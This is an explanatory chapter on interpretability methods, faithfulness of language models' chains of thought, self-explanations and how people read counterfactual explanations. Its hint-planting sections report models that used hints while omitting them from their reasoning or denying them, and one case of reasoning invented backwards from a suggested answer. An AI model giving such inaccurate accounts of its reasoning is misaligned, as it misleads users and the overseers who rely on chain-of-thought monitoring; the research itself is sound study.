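### A network that adds three numbers

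Patching can show that a place in the network matters without showing what it stands for. Causal abstraction is a tested match between a network's internal states and the variables of a simpler causal model. Suppose that another network also adds three numbers, and that we don't know how. We might guess that it works as a person would:

- S = x + y
- output = S + z

Geiger and colleagues use an interchange intervention to test the hypothesis that some place in the network, L, contains S. The intervention makes the same swap in the network and in the simple model.

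Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), with a first sum of 3 and an output of 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6), with a first sum of 9. In the simple model, replacing 3 with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, we copy the activations at L from the source run into the base run. If L contains the first sum, the output should also be 12. An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that L contains the sum of all three numbers.

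A single result of 12 doesn't prove that L contains x + y, because the swap would also give 12 if L contained y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (10 + 2). With the source (4, 6, 9), the result would be 16 for y + z, 15 for x + z and 13 for x + y. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the simple model to agree for every base and source. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the network passes this test for S, and for another place that should contain z, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

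Real networks rarely agree with a simple model on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

- accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

Node A in the earlier network scores badly. That network always adds correctly, but swapping A never changes its output, so the output matches the simple model's only when the base and the source have the same first sum, which is true of 6.7 per cent of pairs.

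The score also depends on which swaps we include. If we count only those that should change the output, node A scores zero. The difference can be large with yes-or-no outputs. If 80 per cent of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a place in the network that has no effect on the answer will score 80 per cent.

Concepts are often spread over several neurons. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and let S = x + y. One neuron contains 0.6S + 0.8z, another contains 0.8S − 0.6z, and the output is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which always equals S + z. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with its value from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing only the first neuron's value gives 14.4, and replacing only the second's gives 6.6. To get 12, we have to replace the combination 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second, which equals S, and keep z unchanged.

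*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns such combinations by rotating the activations into new coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe applying it to a network trained on two pairs of shapes to decide whether the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. The network's weights did not show how it did this. After a suitable rotation, its states matched a simple procedure that checks each pair and then compares the two results.

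### Looking for concepts without a hypothesis

For most of what a language model does, nobody has a simple model to test. Sparse autoencoders look for candidate concepts in the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network with two parts. The encoder, φ, turns the activations a into a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and the decoder, ψ, rebuilds the activations from the list. Training minimises

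- average of ‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ × ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in the list, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the activations, called an internal feature. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts in which it is active. They can also have a language model write a description and measure how well that description predicts the feature's activity in new texts.

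In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used closely related features to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They replaced part of the network's computation with one built from these features, then drew attribution graphs, whose arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to the answer, Austin. It also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement, its arrows are only hypotheses about the original network. To test them, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original network and activated features for California. The model then output "Sacramento".

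Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so we can't infer from them how the model typically produces an answer. In one example, the model's explanation of how it had added two numbers didn't match the graph.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful experiment may leave more than one explanation standing. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles one out.

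Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. Suppose a network contains two separate procedures for adding three numbers. The first adds x and y, then z, and the second adds y and z, then x. The network outputs the larger of the two results, which are normally equal. If researchers delete the second procedure, every output stays correct, so they could report that the network adds x and y first. They would have equal reason to report that it adds y and z first if they deleted the first procedure instead.

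An interchange intervention can expose the mistake. With (4, 5, 6) as the base and (1, 2, 3) as the source, replacing the first sum in the first procedure with its value from the source lowers that procedure's result from 15 to 9. The second procedure still gives 15, so the output stays at 15.

Stricter tests can still leave more than one explanation. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms and matched them to internal states, more than one algorithm fitted. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large language model, so it is hard to estimate how many would fit.

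A flexible method of matching makes the problem worse. Suppose a network stores 1, 2 and 3 separately and adds all three in its last step, so it never computes the sum of the first two. A map could still read the stored numbers and add the first two, giving 3. To change that sum to 9, the map writes 4, 5 and 3 into the network. The network then outputs 12, as the simple model predicts, even though only the map computes the first sum.

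This map only has to add, but an unrestricted map could carry out any step. Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), prove under fairly weak assumptions that for any algorithm and any network, some map will match the two. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, even though the models couldn't do the task.

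Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. That rules out the most extreme cases, but a network may store some concepts in a form that no linear map can find. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build linearity into the theory and would treat each proposed match as a hypothesis to test experimentally. Given Sutter and colleagues' result, such experiments need to limit what the map may do.

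Sparse autoencoders face a similar difficulty. Also in 2025, Heap and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights, and automated descriptions of the features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so a feature can be active whenever "Texas" appears, and a description can predict this correctly. A high score therefore doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Random networks are a useful control here, as they were in Adebayo and colleagues' tests of heat maps.

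Joshi and colleagues point out that if the tone and topic of the texts always change together, no amount of such text will separate a feature for tone from one for topic. Separating them requires texts in which one changes without the other.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which of Pearl's levels a claim belongs to. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

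At the level of association, a probe may predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This is evidence that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. At the level of intervention, replacing the activations may change how often the model refuses the tested prompts. This result doesn't show that those activations are the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). At the counterfactual level, the question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got through. The answer holds for that run and may not carry over to others.

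The following table adapts their comparisons of common claims with the evidence for them.

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with this concept | A probe can predict the concept from the activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are a unique set of concepts | A sparse set of features rebuilds the activations well |
| Automated description | The feature stands for the described concept | The description predicts when the feature is active in new text |
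| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
| Steering (adding a direction to the activations) | The model has an internal variable for politeness | Adding the direction makes the outputs more polite |

To find out how common such gaps are, they examined 186 claims in 50 papers. They classed "correlates with" as a claim about association, "causally affects" as a claim about intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used stronger wording than the method supported. When they read conventional phrases more leniently, the figure was 47 per cent.

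Language models did the coding, and a panel of seven models agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The result also depends heavily on how "encodes" is interpreted, since many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can find the information there. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and present the figure as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the papers, not as an estimate of how many findings are wrong.

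They also place the claim that a state was necessary for an output at the counterfactual level, so average patching effects cannot establish it. For a single input, however, anyone with access to the network can remove the state and observe the output. Deciding what counts as removal is harder, because the result depends on the replacement value. In the network that adds x and y first, setting the first sum to zero changes the output for (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 3, and setting it to its average, 9, changes the output to 12. For (4, 5, 6), replacing the first sum with the average changes nothing because the sum is already 9, even though the network uses it. Attribution methods have the same problem when they have to choose a value for an empty field.

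Removing part of a network can also make its contribution to the original output look smaller than it was, because other parts may compensate. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss.

### Steps that never reach the output

The most detailed experiments of this kind so far come from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They looked for activations linked to words that a model might produce later, even if it never does. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

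- J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h stands for the activations, t for the position of the change and t′ for the same or a later position. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and applying the network's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. Because of the averaging, a high score reflects what the activations tend to do in many contexts, not only in the current one.

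In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored highly in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used the middle step before it had computed the answer, and that the "spider" swap did not work only because the "spider" direction already contained something of the answer, 8.

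Gurnee and colleagues also represented the middle steps without the lens, by averaging the activations from prompts that implied the same concept. They split each average into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, although that part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions.

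Another experiment shows even more clearly than the BERT study that information can be readable in a model without being used for a given task. The model received a passage in Spanish and one of four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of them. The researchers then replaced it with "French". When the task was to name the language, the answer changed to "French", and when it was to name a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar for eight passages. A probe would have found the language in every case, but this representation of the language affected only two of the four kinds of task.

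These swaps are less open to Sutter and colleagues' objection than a flexible map would be. The lens directions come from an average over a thousand prompts, not from a search for a match with one algorithm. The same swap from France to China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

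The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The lens has more directions than the activations have dimensions, so the same activations can be divided among those directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues choose a division that uses few directions, which is reasonable but doesn't show that this division is the only correct one.

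Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an introduction to the work for general readers, compares the activations with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning. The comparison is about function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. The swaps are evidence of what the activations do, regardless of what we call them.

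### Understanding and usefulness

In 2025, some researchers began to judge interpretability by what it helps people do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders and found that ordinary probes worked better on unfamiliar prompts. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues at the company argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would advance an important goal. Researchers would then measure progress by performance on those tasks rather than by how well they reconstruct activations or describe features.

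This would have prevented some disappointments, since Heap and colleagues' random networks also scored well on such measures. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail at the real goal. Suppose a monitor detects harmful requests almost perfectly because all the harmful requests in the test were short. It would miss long ones, and the test results would not show the problem.

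A researcher could discover this failure without any theory of the network by testing the monitor on long requests, but would first have to suspect that length matters. Knowing which activations the monitor relies on, and what changes them, can help researchers choose which tests to run. Joshi and colleagues hope that formal conditions for identifiability will eventually make it possible to predict such failures, but accept that this still has to be tried. If a monitor has to work next month, broader testing is probably the better use of time.

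One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments meets both standards. If a model's unstated reasoning depends on representations of words it might produce, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should also affect what it does when uninterrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in ordinary, uninterrupted tasks, although they hadn't trained it on those directly. When they removed the new representations from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared. This supports their explanation over other reasons why training on ethical statements might have improved the model's behaviour.

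Similar experiments could help people contest decisions. Suppose a lender's network has no field for ethnicity but can infer it from surnames and postcodes. An auditor could look for this information with a probe, swap it between two applicants' runs, and see whether the decisions change. The auditor would need access to the network's activations, which applicants don't have. The swap would also have to leave other information about the postcode, such as local house prices, unchanged. Otherwise the auditor could mistake an effect of house prices for an effect of ethnicity.

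## What language models say about their own decisions

A lender could also have a language model read the application and decide. If the refused applicant asked why, the model might reply that savings of 25,000 are too small to cover the instalments in a bad month. Researchers call this reply a self-explanation. It gives a cause in terms she can reason with, and nobody has to calculate attribution scores or examine the network's internals.

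But the self-explanation is another output of the model, and it has its own causes. A language model generates text in short pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. When it explains the refusal, that text already includes the refusal. The model has also learned from a vast number of explanations written by people, so it could produce a sensible paragraph about low savings whatever had led to the decision. Boge and Mosig's point about evidence applies here. Reading the paragraph doesn't help us find out whether savings mattered if we would expect the same paragraph either way.

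We have to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the file contains a note from a branch manager who would turn this applicant down. If the model approves the same application without the note, then the note made a difference, and an explanation that mentions only savings is incomplete. Savings may have mattered too, since the model might have ignored the note if the applicant had saved 35,000. A test like this can show that an explanation is incomplete without showing that the stated reason is false.

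### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a self-explanation with the computation itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the method that children learn at school:

- add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15
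- carry the 1
- add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9

The attribution graph showed something else. Two paths ran side by side:

- size: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92
- last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5

The first path gives only an approximate answer, and the second can't distinguish 85 from 95. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

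The model's explanation is a correct theory of addition, and is more general than the method in the graph because carrying works for numbers of any length. But it is a false account of how the model reached this answer. The two accounts also predict different answers if we could make the last-digit path respond as if 59 ended in 0, without changing the estimate of size. The two-path method would give 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to 92. Someone who carried but misread the 9 as a 0 would add 6 and 0, carry nothing, and answer 86.

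The researchers made a similar change in a different text, where the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the correct year was 1995. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active here. When the researchers replaced them with the features for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The last-digit features therefore affect the output and don't just reflect what the model is working on.

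Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such help, so its explanations need not match how it calculates.

This case covers only one model and one kind of sum, and *Circuit Tracing* explains that the graph comes from a replacement model that only approximates the original. The prompt also asked for a one-word answer, so the model could not write out its steps. If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it can use those words as it continues, and the school method may then be a true account of what it did.

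### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test it by planting a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models questions with misleading features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

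In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that stated they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

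Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, chosen at random.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

The experiment used 498 questions and took 41,832 runs. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

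These figures come from a strict method, in which another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. Young also used a looser method, which counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table shows the percentage of cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

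| What the hint claimed | Strict scorer | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. Nearly all the reasoning in those cases mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them the strict scorer didn't find that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A model can report an opinion in its reasoning and then argue for the same answer as if it had reached it independently. In the loan example, the model might write that it had noted the manager's comment but was refusing the applicant because of her savings. That could mislead her more than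 leaving out the comment.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. A rate like this therefore applies to a model tested with particular hints and a particular scorer.

Someone who sees only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of hints but suppress this in what they tell the user. The difference may instead arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and discuss little.

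Developers also read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have helped produce that answer. Reasoning written before the answer may have helped, or the model might have given the same answer without it. Hint tests don't show which is true, because they check only what the text mentions.

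Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint, because a network's computation runs through many parts at once and any short account of it has to omit something. They took chains of thought judged unfaithful on this basis and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had needed the text. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 72 per cent for the larger models.

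They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let x be the question without the hint, x_h the question with it, and c and c_h the reasoning the model writes in each case. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

- direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In an invented example, a model has a 10 per cent probability of giving the hinted answer when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 30 per cent, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Removing the hint but inserting the reasoning it prompted raises the probability from 10 to 45 per cent, so the indirect effect is 35 points. The hint therefore affects the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

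When three small models received a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was above zero on every dataset and often about as large as the direct effect. When attached data in the prompt contained the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests the models mostly added the reasoning to an answer they already had. When black squares marked the suggested answer, the indirect effect was generally larger.

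A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still be a false account of how the model reached it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the reasoning changed to match. The written 0.8 leads to the final answer, since 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the text might well pass a test of whether the answer depends on it, even though a reader would wrongly think that the 0.8 came from calculating a cosine.

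On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph contained the step the model described, which was taking the square root of 64. A wrong suggestion didn't change this result. The contrast fits the idea that the same model's written reasoning can be accurate on one problem and invented on another.

Zaman and Srivastava have another argument that explanations omitting a hint are often merely incomplete. They sampled many answers to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention the professor. It was close to 90 per cent for one model but below 50 per cent for the other two. For the attached data and the black squares, it hardly rose. This doesn't help an applicant much, because an applicant gets only one explanation. The model that judged the texts was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it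 found only 31 per cent of the real ones. The researchers repeated their tests of whether the reasoning mattered, using texts that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions didn't change.

### Reasons that people invent

People also give confident explanations that are wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly all the shoppers denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

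Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions by applying a general theory. For example, a shopper who has just chosen a pair of stockings knows that shoppers prefer well-made ones, and concludes that this pair must have been better made than the others. In their other experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation tended to guess the same reasons that the participants gave. If the participants had been observing the causes of their own behaviour, they should have explained it more accurately than the outsiders did.

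Claude's account of how it adds numbers is also a sound general theory applied to a case it doesn't fit. Zerilli argues that machines should not have to explain themselves better than people do. That argument is less reassuring when a judge's stated reasons may be invented too. But a model's stated reasons are easier to check than a shopper's, because we can rerun the model with one thing changed.

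The comparison with outsiders is useful for models too. If a model has some access to its own workings, it should be able to describe them better than another model could.

### Training models to report on themselves

Researchers need a ground truth, an independent record of the correct report, to train a model to report accurately or to test whether it already does. The model's own behaviour is the easiest ground truth to obtain. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers to other prompts, then checked the predictions against those answers. The models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same record of behaviour did.

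Researchers can also create the ground truth themselves. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options, such as different loans, by giving each attribute a randomly chosen weight. The training examples never stated the weights, but the models could report them with some accuracy. Training them to report some weights also made them better at reporting others. Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the activations for a concept to a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Even the best model detected and named the concept only about a fifth of the time.

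*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each word of a text by its influence on the model's prediction, then trains the model to name the highest-scoring word. These scores substitute for truly faithful explanations, which the paper acknowledges aren't available to train on. A model trained this way can learn to report what the score measures, including any errors in the score.

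The most ambitious attempt is by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to answer three types of question about a target model, each with its own ground truth:

| Question | Ground truth |
|---|---|
| Which inputs activate this internal feature? | An automated description of the feature |
| What happens if we replace this activation? | The result of activation patching |
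| What happens if we remove these words from the prompt? | The target model's output without them |

The third question is the one that hint tests ask, since the words removed can be a hint.

For the first question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion adjustable weights. Another language model scored the answers out of 100 by comparing them with the existing descriptions. A trained copy of the target scored 76, while an untrained copy scored 40. Repeating the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58. A different model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, scored 70. A much larger Llama model scored 64, or 74 after the researchers first taught it to translate the target's activations into its own.

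Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. The evidence is mixed, because Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, matched the target's own score of 77. Similarity to the target may be what helps, since a model is very similar to itself and Li and colleagues find that similar models explain each other better. The explaining copy also changes during training while the target stays the same, so even in the best case the copy is describing a closely related model rather than itself.

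The feature descriptions used as ground truth have weaknesses. Heap and colleagues found that automated descriptions can score well even for networks with random weights. The trained copy's descriptions also predicted the features' activity slightly better than the descriptions it had learned from. The results of patching and of removing words are stronger ground truth because anyone can repeat the tests. A model that learned to predict these results reliably would save researchers many experiments, whether or not this counts as introspection.

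### What an imperfect report is good for

Someone who has to work with a model may care less about how it reached one answer than about what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much a self-explanation helps with this. They gave 18 models short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other models then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

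- gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

The explanations also helped more than those by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Nisbett and Wilson's participants did no better than outsiders in this kind of comparison. Mayne and colleagues take the result as evidence of self-knowledge, but a model might achieve it without observing anything about itself. If training has led a model to treat age as important in heart disease, this will affect both its diagnoses and its general statements about the disease, so its explanation will fit its behaviour better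 than another model's would.

As with surrogates, accurate predictions don't show that an explanation describes the process. Claude's account of carrying would let us predict its answer to almost any sum it gets right. It fails only when we ask about the steps, for example to find out which mistakes Claude is likely to make.

Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues classed about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it is better not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

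Cases like this, which suggest that models hide their biases, weren't typical. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the next case differed in education or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age didn't affect how often the explanations misled. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features.

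An applicant could also ask what would have changed the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit their own input just enough to change their prediction, then runs them on the edited text to see if it does. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success, and most edits were small. But a model can succeed without much self-knowledge. Changing "I loved this film" to "I hated this film" would change any competent reader's verdict, so larger models may succeed more often because they are better readers.

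Where the answer comes from may not matter to the applicant as long as somebody checks it. If the model's output says that savings of 30,000 would have been enough, the lender can enter that figure, leave the manager's note in the file, and run the application again. If the result is still a refusal, the lender can remove the note and see whether that changes it.

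## What people infer from explanations

A lender that reruns an application can confirm that its explanation is true of its model, but not that the applicant will understand it. If she is told that savings of 30,000 would have been enough, she may start saving, but she may also conclude that her income didn't count, or that having savings makes people repay their loans. Neither follows from the explanation. Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out how they interpret explanations and whether explanations help them make better decisions.

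### How people explain events

People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, according to Miller, who surveyed more than 250 social science publications. The answer depends on the comparison. Suppose the applicant has a colleague who also earns 75,000 but has saved 35,000 and got a loan. If she asks why the lender refused her and not her colleague, the answer is her savings, because their incomes are the same. If she compares herself with a brother who has also saved 25,000 but earns 110,000, the answer is her income.

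People rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick out one or two, and their biases affect which ones. They also fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes, which a program that sends everyone the same sentence can't do. They find causes more helpful than statistics. "People with low savings default more often" is unlikely to satisfy anyone without a reason why low savings lead to default. This makes it hard to explain models that have learned only associations, because people may supply the missing cause themselves.

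People can infer a cause from very little evidence. In 2016, Thorstad and Wolff had participants share a lift with a man who moved his hands apart whenever the doors began to close. The doors reopened three times because a hidden assistant was pressing the button. When the researchers asked what had happened, most participants gave explanations in which the man had opened the doors. They were less convinced of this after thinking about it.

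People also overrate their own understanding. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings were high, but they fell after participants tried to write down how each device worked, and fell further after they answered a question such as how to pick the lock. Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion in 2021 among people using a system that predicts whether borrowers will default. So when people say an explanation helped them understand a model, researchers still need to test whether it did.

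An explanation can also fail because people know of a condition that it leaves out. In experiments Ruth Byrne published in 1989, when people learned that lightning storms led to forest fires and that there had been a storm, most concluded that there had been a fire. Far fewer did so if they had also read that dry leaves led to fires, because they realised the storm might not be enough by itself. Similarly, an applicant may doubt that another 5,000 in savings would be enough if she suspects the lender also wants her to have a steady job. The lender could help by stating what else has to stay the same, as Beckers also recommends.

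### Buying an office plant to earn more

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's input, but it sounds like advice about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether people take it that way. They asked 93 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, to imagine that a friend called Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked for their advice.

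They then considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others have little to do with it, such as owning an office plant or a smart watch. A third kind is more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse. For each factor, the participants gave three ratings from 0 to 100:

- whether they would expect people with this factor to earn more
- how confident they were in that answer
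- whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary

Tešić and Hahn used the last rating to measure whether people thought the factor was a cause. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read nothing about AI. Another read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third read the same information plus a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. No real AI system produced the prediction or the explanations.

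The prediction alone made people expect a stronger link between the factors and salary, but it didn't make them more willing to recommend the factors to Tom. Adding the explanations hardly changed expectations, but it led people to recommend the factors more strongly than in either of the other groups. The exceptions were the degree and working in a particular sector, which people already recommended strongly without an explanation. The explanations seem to have affected beliefs about causes, not just beliefs about what goes with a high salary.

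The effect was small, with differences between the groups accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A recommendation is also an imperfect measure of a causal belief. A plant is cheap, so someone who thinks it has only a slight chance of helping Tom might still suggest it. But this can't fully account for the result, because all three groups could have reasoned this way, and only the group that read the explanations gave higher ratings.

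A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and tested a correction. Half the participants in each group also read a note about correlation and causation. Those who received explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The explanations again raised the recommendations of people who hadn't read the note. Those who had read it along with the explanations gave lower recommendations, no longer significantly different from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note did not significantly change any other rating or affect any other group, so it probably didn't just make people more cautious about everything.

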